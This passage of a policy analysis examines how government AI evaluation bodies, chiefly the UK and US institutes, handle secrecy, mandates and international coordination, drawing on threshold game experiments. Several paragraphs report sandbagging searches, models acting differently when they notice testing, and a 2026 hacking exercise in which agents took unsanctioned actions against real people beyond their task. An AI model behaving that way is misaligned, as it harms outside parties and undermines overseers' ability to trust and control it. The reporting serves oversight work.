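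The EU has firmer rules, which mostly favour confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain. This is fair because companies can't refuse the Commission's legal demands. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose "systemic risk", but the Act does not require it to publish its evaluation results.

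Article 78 also limits what the EU can tell its allies, so the EU AI Office may have the least freedom to discuss models even if it ends up with the best access to them. The Commission may share confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries if it has an arrangement with them that adequately protects it. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether either could receive confidential findings this way.

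Canada's ISED recommends that evaluators share as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. This guidance is non-binding and appears in a blog post, part of a series by members of the international network of institutes, which has its own principles on reporting.

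The recommendation on conflicts of interest is more demanding than it looks, because it would require CAISI to state in each report on a Chinese model that its tasks include ensuring American dominance of AI standards.

### Why evaluators keep results secret

Some details are too dangerous to publish. To test whether a model can help with a chemical weapon, evaluators may need a set of questions with correct answers, which amounts to a partial manual. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked such a set, perhaps with harmless invented examples, but keep its contents private.

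Ordinary test questions can also need protection. If evaluators publish them, they may enter the training data of later models, which will then score well without having become more capable. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 suggests how much this can matter. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and never published. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has since launched a separate programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

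Semafor suggests a more strategic reason. Knowing early what a model can do gives a government a head start in both cyber-attack and cyber-defence, and it would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. That is true, but it will not reassure other countries. If a security agency finds that a new model can break into widely used software, its allies may wonder whether the agency is fixing the flaw or keeping it to exploit later.

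Companies may also cooperate less if they expect embarrassing results to become public. This is a serious worry for a body that cannot demand access, but the evidence for it is mixed. UK AISI names models in unflattering reports and still receives versions of models with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities in the same month that the White House stopped CAISI's reports. At least one leading developer seems willing to accept publication, though others may not.

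### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't repeat a secret test, and small choices in testing can change a score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI's scores on a public software test also tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different prompts, tools and computing budgets. Two governments that didn't know about such differences could easily argue over a model when the real difference was in their test setups.

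Error margins matter for the same reason. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score from 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. A government that published only the two scores would mislead its allies about which model was more dangerous.

Secrecy also makes a government's own mistakes harder to catch. The NSA's director helps set the American standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can notice an error. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could skip the review.

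Semafor notes that regulators do not use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars, but argues that AI testing is too immature for the government to have much to hide. If that is right, the government has reason to publish its methods, because outside researchers could help improve them and secrecy makes them look more authoritative than they are.

Other states can't use the result without the framework. Suppose a British minister learns that American agencies reviewed a model and raised no objection. The minister doesn't know what would have counted as an objection. The American threshold concerns only hacking, so the review might not have covered the biological risk the minister was worried about.

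### Publishing the rules and classifying the tests

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in export controls. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American rules on encryption and computer hardware long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

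De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, would apply the same idea to frontier models. The government would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, the maximum length of the review and a fixed list of possible outcomes. It would also release yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The tests themselves and specific technical findings could stay classified.

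The comparison with export controls works less well for the threshold, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, while measurements of a model's hacking ability depend on the test and on how hard the testers try. De Mooy recognises that computing power is easier to measure but a poor guide to danger, because developers can improve a model without using much more computing power. She would use a simple public threshold to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities. That seems sensible, as long as nobody assumes that models below the threshold are safe.

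Publishing the rules would do more to hold the American government to account than to help foreign governments. Another state would know why a review had happened and how it ended, but it couldn't judge whether the testing was sound. To do that, it would also need to know what the evaluators measured, on which version of the model, with what tools and with how much uncertainty. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy suggests that an institute can disclose most of this for a hacking test. Biological tests are harder to disclose, since even a description of the tasks might help an attacker.

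Independent checks could cover some of what has to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers assess the standards used in the classified review. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This is a good remedy for errors inside the American system, and the agencies would still make the final decision. Foreign governments would have less reason to trust the assessments, because the Defense Department sponsors the centers. They would probably put more trust in a joint test that included their own evaluators.

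The two Chinese models show how much the form of publication matters. For GLM-5.2, CAISI described its tests and published the error margins, settings and model version. Another institute could download the same model and repeat the public tests, but not the private ones. It would also need special access to check the American models' scores, because CAISI tested those models with some safeguards disabled. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for leading American models, which the study did not name. Those figures show that Kimi K3 scored lower than its rivals, but not why.

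| What a government publishes | What another state could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Whether the public tests give similar results on the same model, and whether the conclusions follow from the scores | Results from private tests, and scores for models it cannot obtain |
| Summary score | Whether its own tests put the models in roughly the same order | The choice of tests, the settings and how hard the testers tried |
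| Pass or fail statement | Very little, unless the threshold is public and it can test the model itself | Almost everything, including which risks the evaluators examined |
| Silence | Nothing, including whether a test took place | There is no result to trust |

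## How mandates shape what the bodies study

An evaluation body's publications are the best evidence of what it has chosen to study. Many tests stay private, but these bodies publish enough to check whether ministers change the research when they rewrite a mandate.

A mandate can influence researchers through the list of risks it names. A government also decides which ministry or agency hosts the body and how much money it gets. These choices affect whom the body can hire, which developers and security agencies will work with it, and what outside research it can pay for.

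If mandates shape what these bodies study, a body's work should change soon after its mandate does, and bodies with different mandates should ask different questions about the same models. If bodies with different mandates take up the same subject at the same time, the cause is probably something else, such as an AI accident or a jump in what models can do.

### Britain before and after February 2025

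In its founding paper, the UK government gave the institute four areas for its first tests: abilities that could help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The section on society was the broadest, covering psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, trust in democratic institutions, and discrimination.

The UK narrowed its AI Safety Institute's remit when it renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Yet in the same release, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and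 its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

The publications mostly support Hogarth. The AI Security Institute's blog lists 25 posts from February 2024 up to its renaming, and none is mainly about bias, discrimination or privacy. In the review of its first year, the institute listed tests for cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society".

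| Subject | Test priorities of 2023 | Risk areas of May 2025 | On the blog after the renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Tests of American and Chinese models |
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, with details withheld | Whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Self-replication, sabotage, ways to monitor agents |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Yes | Yes | Political persuasion, flattery by chatbots |
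| Democracy and trust | Yes | No separate area | Whether chatbots misinform voters |
| Privacy | Yes | No separate area | A joint test of agents that leak sensitive information |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Absent | Nothing |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Yes, or under consideration | A test for help with fraud, an approach to abuse images |

Ministers removed bias as a subject from the institute's plans more than from its published work. The change probably still had an effect, because under the founding paper the institute's priorities were expected to expand as it grew, and after February 2025 they could no longer expand to include bias.

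In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that month, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition, and its work on AI assurance. These may well help people build fairer systems. But UK AISI is the body that developers allow to test unreleased models, so if it doesn't look for bias, the British government is unlikely to find any before launch.

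The AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team is an example of a new government instruction leading to research. Ministers announced the team in February 2025, and by May the institute had made criminal misuse one of its six risk areas. That summer it advertised for someone to lead the work and for an engineer to study how AI agents could assist criminals, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The institute published its approach to abuse images in December and a method for measuring how much AI helps with fraud in early 2026.

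UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) describes one of the team's early tests, in which researchers and other government staff wrote requests for technical help with crimes. Some requests were openly criminal, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded the requests many times, sent them to a range of models, and used another model to grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The test used only single text questions, and it measured whether models complied, not whether their advice would have worked.

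According to the agenda, the institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models particularly worsen, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. Bias would have had trouble meeting these criteria even if Kyle had never mentioned it because, although it can be widespread, it also occurs in systems much simpler than frontier models.

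Research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably act as people intend, survived the renaming easily. A day after the agenda came out, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that no known technical method for reducing the risks of misalignment was reliable beyond human-level AI. The team planned to sketch "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and look for gaps in them. It hoped to turn many of these into well-defined problems that specialists in other fields, such as theoretical computer science, could solve. This work is long-term and speculative, and a government that wanted only immediate help against criminals would probably have stopped it.

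### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public account of what the institute studies. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems and covers chemistry and biology, hacking, agents, safeguards, loss of control, effects on society, and models that anyone can download. The institute combined its results to show trends and did not name the models or their developers.

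| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5 per cent success in late 2023 | Over 40 per cent |
| Length of hacking task a model completes half the time | Under ten minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40 per cent below the expert score in 2022 | Up to 60 per cent above it |
| Advice on laboratory problems | First model to beat experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90 per cent above the expert score |

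The comparisons with experts need care because people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 38 per cent on the biology questions, which the institute had deliberately made difficult. A model that scored 60 per cent higher than they did therefore got about 61 per cent and still got many questions wrong.

In another study, people who are not scientists wrote instructions for a virology experiment, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. This is stronger evidence of danger than a quiz score because it measures what a person can do with the model. Carrying out the instructions is harder than writing them, but the institute reported that novices had also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

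The institute found almost no connection between how capable a model was and how well its safeguards resisted attack. Protection depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put in, and safeguards against biological misuse were among the strongest. This matters to governments because a company's next model will not become safer just by becoming more capable.

To study loss of control, the institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. It found no model that reasoned openly about sandbagging. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that its monitor could have missed subtler behaviour.

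The section on society is surprisingly large, given that the body had just put "Security" in its name. A third of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. In another survey, 32 per cent of chatbot users had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. An experiment found that talking to a chatbot and searching the internet had almost the same effect on people's political knowledge.

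Criminal misuse, by contrast, has no chapter of its own. Ministers had created the criminal misuse team only ten months earlier, while the institute had been collecting results on biology and hacking for two years. An institute can start a programme quickly under a new mandate, but it needs time to gather evidence, so its largest reports will partly reflect the priorities of earlier ministers.

The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions. Its blog listed no second edition by the end of October 2026, but the institute had published many separate results. In one, it found that new open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

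### Money, staff and hosts

British evaluators can study flattery, voters and laboratory work at the same time partly because they have a lot of money. The UK's science and technology department gave UK AISI £66 million (about $89 million) for the financial year 2025–26 and planned £60 million (about $80 million) a year for the next four years, with both conversions at the October 2026 exchange rate (DSIT, 2025). The American center gets $10 million a year, according to Mint.

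The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more technical staff than the dozen or so people the American institute started with. A team that small has to pick a few subjects and will naturally start with the ones its minister has named. AISI has enough staff to study subjects that its mandate permits but that no minister has asked about recently.

The renaming did not bring the British institute more money. Eight months later, DSIT planned a small cut and described the funding as enough to "maintain current operations". The big increase came after a summer of accidents in AI testing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an extra £120 million ($161 million in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The Treasury did not say how many years this would cover, but over four years it would raise the planned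 budget by half.

The Treasury tied the money to testing new systems and developing technical standards. It funded other organisations to cover other subjects, with £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £23 million over three years for an institute to study AI's economic effects. UK AISI had worked on both subjects, and ran a pilot study on workplace productivity in early 2026. UK AISI may find such studies harder to justify once a specialised body exists.

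UK AISI's host department also changed in July 2026, when the new prime minister broke up DSIT and responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office also took charge of getting the civil service to use AI. The move could help the institute's warnings reach the people who decide how government uses AI, or it could push staff towards helping with adoption. There is no good way to tell yet, because a serious accident in the institute's own testing began within days of the announcement and took up much of its attention that autumn.

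Partners influence research less visibly. The defence laboratory helps assess what models can do in science, and the institute left the details of that work out of its public agenda. Developers influence research through the access they give. UK AISI wrote in the Trends Report that it might underestimate what models can do, partly because it often could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples). When its testers try to break a model's safeguards, they count an attempt as successful if the model's answer violates the developer's own policy, so these tests will not reveal anything harmful that the policy permits.

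In 2025, Kyle reduced this dependence slightly by telling the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", but most of the strongest models are closed.

Grants let the institute support research it lacks the staff to do. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 per project for research on "systemic AI safety", the risks that appear when many people and organisations rely on AI. The programme continued after the institute was renamed, though the post announcing its 20 winners was titled "Strengthening AI resilience". Another fund opened in March 2025 for "clear, tangible security solutions", with priority for ideas that would not go ahead without the money, according to DSIT (2025). By February 2026 the institute and its partners had put together £27 million for alignment research and chosen the first 60 projects.

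### The American body and Chinese models

The US institute's early published tests were of American models. It worked with UK AISI to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, both before release. The next joint model test on UK AISI's blog, in July 2026, was of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

In June 2025, the commerce secretary told CAISI to evaluate rival countries' models. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 fit that instruction.

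This could have two other explanations. Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, so those models are easy to test. The White House's halt on CAISI's reports, which eased in July 2026 for Chinese models, may also make the center look more interested in China than it is.

The June 2025 instruction is the most plausible reason that CAISI studied DeepSeek's models specifically as Chinese models. Ease of access can't be the main explanation, because CAISI also had agreements with American developers. UK AISI had similar access, and in spring 2026 it published evaluations that named Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The halt on publishing doesn't explain the DeepSeek reports either, because CAISI released them before the halt.

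UK AISI tested some of the same models to answer a different question. Its study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro examined how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. British officials can learn from it how soon criminals may be able to download a dangerous ability, whatever country it comes from, while American officials learn more about a competitor from CAISI's work. Both questions are legitimate, and the difference between them closely matches the difference between the two mandates.

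The US government also removed privacy and discrimination from its list of tasks, four months after Kyle dropped bias in Britain. The similarity suggests that both mandates followed a change in political mood, which would make them the immediate cause of a change in research but not the original one.

CAISI's work on AI agents, such as the voluntary practices of October 2026, fits its mandate less closely. British evaluators, who had a different mandate but had seen the same accidents, were working on the same problem that autumn.

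### What smaller bodies do

Smaller institutes cannot cover as many risks as UK AISI, so their choice of topics shows their priorities. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with tests in nine languages, while UK AISI led the part on cyber-attacks. A research centre for digital trust hosts Singapore's institute, and the topics the institute led concern whether ordinary users can rely on an agent. UK AISI took the subject that matters most to its security partners.

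A country can write guidance on reporting test results, as Canada's innovation ministry has done, without a large laboratory or early access to a model. Everyone else's tests become more useful if they follow the guidance. The work also suits a ministry used to working with industry.

Australia's institute is newer. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that the minister responsible, Tim Ayres, told senators it had received "substantial investment" to monitor and test AI and make recommendations, and that its abilities would "evolve over time". The independent senator David Pocock questioned whether the government understood the risks. In May 2026 the institute agreed to share research findings with UK AISI and work with it on good testing practice. That is a sensible choice for a new body, but its early work may reflect British priorities as much as Australian ones.

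South Korea's institute aims to support Korean AI companies, which suggests it would produce more practical tests and guidance for them and less work on extreme risks from foreign models. But an institute's stated aims are only weak evidence of what its researchers work on.

### Accidents, experts and better models

The best alternative to the mandate as an explanation for what UK AISI studies is a July 2026 incident in which agents in one of its hacking exercises acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test.

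The researchers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. The researchers had also switched off some of the developers' protections to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to believe they could not solve the task as intended. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it.

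The institute changed its methods as a result. It now requires researchers to justify internet access in a test, and it said it was building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It was also checking that tasks were solvable as intended and searching past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

Its published research followed, though no minister had rewritten the mandate to ask for any of it. In late September the body reported that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It then published an account of its new security measures on 1 October, its view of good technical practice for developers on 12 October, and an investigation of the behaviour behind the July accident on 23 October.

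Loss of control had been one of the institute's four research areas since 2023, before the accident. The institute released tools for isolating agents in August 2025, and in March 2026 it published a test of whether agents can break out of the software containers that hold them. The accident made this work urgent, and the institute had people who could investigate what went wrong because its mandate had allowed it to hire them.

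The accidents also changed what the government wanted from its public bodies. The October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Here the research problem came before the new mandate, the opposite of what happened with criminal misuse.

Growing capabilities explain much of the increase in work on hacking. After "Security" was added to the institute's name in February 2025, its blog had no post mainly about models' hacking ability for the rest of that year. It then had at least eight on AI and hacking between late February and late July 2026. If the new name had caused the increase, it should have come sooner. In spring 2026, a second model followed Mythos Preview in completing one of the institute's simulated attacks. Evaluators could now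 learn things about hacking that they could not have learned by testing weaker models.

Kyle gave rising capabilities as a reason for the renaming, citing in his letter a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. If he was right, better models led to both the new mandate and some of the new research, so the mandate was not responsible for all of that research.

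Staff expertise probably matters most for subjects that ministers seldom discuss. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, joined in 2024 after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its research leaders also include Chris Summerfield of the University of Oxford. The institute continued to publish on alignment and on how chatbots influence people, although neither line of research obviously helps to fight crime or cyber-attacks. A government that wants different research may have to change whom it hires, which takes longer than renaming the institute.

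The mandate best explains which topics the bodies leave out and whose models they single out. Political leaders chose to drop bias in early 2025, though nothing about the technology had made it less important. They also chose to have CAISI study Chinese models as a separate category, which no accident had required, and to create the criminal misuse team. The mandate explains much less about the 2026 work on hacking and containment, which UK AISI could have done under its original name and nearly all of its original instructions.

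## Why test results are said to help states coordinate

Evaluation bodies with different mandates study different questions, but any government can read what they publish. Supporters of these bodies hope that the results will do more than inform ministers at home. They think evidence can help states that distrust each other agree to limit dangerous AI. The argument has four steps:

1. States disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and so about how much they should give up to avoid the danger.
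2. Tests that all of them trust bring their estimates closer together.
3. States with similar estimates can agree on a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer must stop or add protections.
4. A threshold turns a vague promise into one that other states can check.

In 2023 the UK government wrote that its AI Safety Institute would move discussion of AI away from the "speculative and philosophical" and towards the "scientific and empirical". It later described the first international scientific report on advanced AI as a landmark in building a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks. Scholars writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, took climate change as their model and called a shared scientific picture "an important first step toward collective action".

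In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet suggested that the institutes could agree on how much computing power should trigger an evaluation, and help determine which risks are intolerable.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Belfield imagines the most ambitious version, in which the network of institutes grows over years or decades into an International AI Agency. The institutes would first run evaluations and work more closely together. Governments would then agree on safeguards at their AI summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

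Test results cannot settle some disputes about AI, because those disputes have little to do with how dangerous it is. When Donald Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", for example, he was at least partly objecting to who would make the rules.

### Two states and one danger

A simple example shows the uses and limits of evidence. Two states are each deciding whether to hold back a risky kind of AI development. A state loses 3 by holding back, and unless both hold back, each loses 10 with probability *p*. The numbers are invented and the units don't matter.

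If the other state holds back, a state that also holds back loses 3 for certain, while a state that carries on loses 10 × *p* on average. Holding back is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above 0.3.

Suppose one state's experts put *p* at 0.5 and the other's put it at 0.2. The more worried state expects to lose 5 without an agreement and would accept a loss of 3 to avoid that. The less worried state expects to lose only 2, so it prefers to take the risk. The states fail to agree even though both are honest. If both conclude from good tests that *p* is 0.5, both prefer mutual restraint and an agreement becomes possible.

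It is still not certain. This table gives a state's average loss when *p* is 0.5:

| What the state does | If the other restrains | If the other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | 8 |
| Carries on | 5 | 5 |
| Carries on, and gains 4 by breaking an agreement | 1 | 5 (there is no agreement to break) |

A state that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and still faces the danger, so if each state expects the other to carry on, both will. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which cooperating is in a player's own interest if enough others cooperate too. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the same situation among large emitters of greenhouse gases, each of which would gain from cutting emissions if it were confident that enough others would do the same.

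How confident a state must be that the other will show restraint depends on the danger. At *p* = 0.5, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. At *p* = 0.9, 34 per cent is enough. Strong evidence of danger can therefore make up for some lack of trust. But each state also needs to know what the other believes, so a secret American test could convince officials in Washington without helping to bring about an agreement with Beijing.

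The example has so far left out the fear of falling behind, which is probably what worries governments most. Suppose that a state gains an advantage of 4 if it carries on while its rival keeps to the agreement. Its average loss from cheating is now 10 × *p* − 4, and it will keep its promise only if *p* is above 0.7. At a shared estimate of 0.5, it would lose an average of 1 by cheating and 3 by keeping its promise.

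Two states can agree about the danger of AI and still face a prisoners' dilemma, in which both would be better off if both showed restraint, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. Evidence can settle a disagreement about risk, but it doesn't remove the incentive to defect unless it shows that the danger is very great.

A penalty can remove that incentive. At *p* = 0.5, any penalty above 2 makes cheating unattractive if the other state is sure to notice. If the other state would notice only half the time, the penalty has to be above 4. Belfield's limit on chip imports would be such a penalty, and his inspections would make detection more likely.

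Evidence can also make an agreement less likely. If both states concluded from tests that *p* was only 0.2, neither would give up 3 to avoid an average loss of 2. That is the right decision if the estimate is right, but it means that better testing won't always lead to more restraint.

### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a similar problem in a laboratory experiment with real money. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15.

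Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. Some groups knew the exact threshold, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 chips. The experimenters also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss.

| What the students knew | Average contribution per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
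| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation. When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but most contributed less than they had pledged when they didn't know it. Only two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, each because a single member broke a pledge.

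The economic theory behind the experiment helps explain this. Barrett argued in a theoretical paper that when avoiding a catastrophe is clearly worth the cost, countries have reason to keep an agreement without outside enforcement, because a country that cheats brings the disaster on itself. If nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe is, a country can tell itself that its own small contribution probably won't matter.

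In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then asked how much uncertainty it takes to ruin cooperation. In their model, an expensive chip costs a student €1 and pays back €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W*. The chip is worth buying only if *W* is below about 15.8.

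They tested this with another 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. The benefit of better knowledge can therefore depend more on whether it takes the players across the dividing line than on how large the improvement is.

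In these games, the uncertainty stayed the same throughout. States would be more likely to start out ignorant and learn something on the way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) studies that situation. The 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, and some groups received better information halfway through. The experimenters compared how many groups contributed at least $120, which was the known threshold in one version and the average of the possible thresholds in the others.

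| Information about the threshold | Groups contributing at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90 per cent |
| Between $0 and $240 | 30 per cent |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | 40 per cent |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | 70 per cent |

With only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 30 to 70 per cent wasn't statistically significant. Only a fifth of the groups with the most precise warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although this would have cost each player just $22 out of $40.

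Groups that know exactly where a threshold lies can still fail to reach it when doing so is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 people, which set one known threshold at half of the players' money and another at three quarters. Every group reached the lower threshold, but only 64 per cent reached the higher one. When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28 per cent of groups contributed enough to reach its average value.

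These experiments only partly support the argument about AI. Everyone in a group had the same information, so they shared the same uncertainty. The experimenters didn't test a disagreement like the one between 0.5 and 0.2, the kind that trusted evaluations are supposed to resolve.

The word "threshold" also means something different in AI evaluation. In the experiments it is the total effort needed to prevent disaster, while an AI evaluator measures what a model can do. A test might show that a model can help a novice make a virus, but it can't show how many developers have to hold back, or for how long, to prevent an epidemic. Even with excellent tests, governments could still be as uncertain about this as the students who knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200.

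Governments could agree on a threshold, such as a score on a hacking test. That would make cheating easier to define, but it would not reproduce the effect in the experiments. Crossing the threshold in the experiments caused the loss automatically, whereas a state that crosses an agreed threshold may lose nothing.

The finding about the size of the loss is more encouraging, since it suggests that governments needn't agree on exactly how bad a disaster would be. But even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was more than a student's fair share of the cost of preventing it, so the finding may not apply to a government that thinks the danger might be imaginary.

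The players were also equals gambling small sums, while states differ greatly in power and can reward or punish each other for years. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such games to real negotiations. Although the experiments are good evidence about how incentives change when people learn where a danger begins, they are a poor guide to what the US and Chinese governments would do.

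### The climate panel, the nuclear agency and the ozone treaty

People who want experts to help governments cooperate on AI usually cite one of three precedents. The experts had a different job in each.

| Precedent | What the experts do | What gives their work force | Could national AI evaluation bodies do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assess the published research | Governments choose whether to act on it | Largely, and they can add tests of their own |
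| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspect nuclear sites and materials | Treaties oblige states to let inspectors in | Hardly, outside their own jurisdictions |
| Expert panels of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Review the science regularly so that governments can revise the limits | A treaty with binding limits and trade restrictions | Partly, if governments first agree on limits |

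The climate panel summarises research and does not tell governments which policies to adopt. It has done much to establish a common view of global warming, but countries still promise less than their own goals require. Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2012 that the cuts countries had pledged after the Copenhagen summit virtually guaranteed that they would miss their 2°C target. The two-state example would predict this result when states agree about a danger but still gain by leaving the work to others.

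National evaluation bodies are well suited to assessment. Unlike the climate panel, they can run a new test when existing research doesn't answer a question. But each is much less independent of its own government than an international panel is of any single government.

The nuclear agency's inspectors check that states are not diverting material from civilian uses to weapons. Belfield finds the comparison with AI attractive because training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive facilities. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has between six and 59 manufacturers. He admits that the comparison would be much weaker if developers could train powerful models with less computing power or across many sites.

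No national evaluation body can hold a foreign developer to a promise not to build a model. UK AISI can't send inspectors to a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen. The EU AI Office's legal powers come closest, but they depend on a company wanting European customers. The British and American bodies tested Kimi K3 after its release, but testing a foreign model at that stage comes too late to enforce such a promise.

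The ozone treaty is the most useful precedent. Its panels report at least every four years, and the parties can then tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. In 1987 the parties agreed that developed countries would halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992 they had replaced that target with a near-total ban from 1996.

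Regular revision would suit AI, because a sensible limit for one generation of models may be pointless for the next. Evaluation bodies could report how models had improved and recommend a new limit. But the ozone panels had a treaty to revise, and AI has no equivalent.

The ozone treaty also addressed cheating by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg credit these restrictions with changing countries' incentives. A country that loses more from the restrictions than it saves by staying out will want to join as long as others do. Barrett and Dannenberg give technical standards as another method. Under the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, a standard for oil tankers became more valuable to each country as others adopted it.

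Evaluation bodies might help states adopt a common standard. If many countries accepted the same test, a developer could test its model once and sell it in all of them, which would give other countries a reason to accept the test too. But a common test does not itself limit what anyone builds, and governments would still have to set consequences for failing it.

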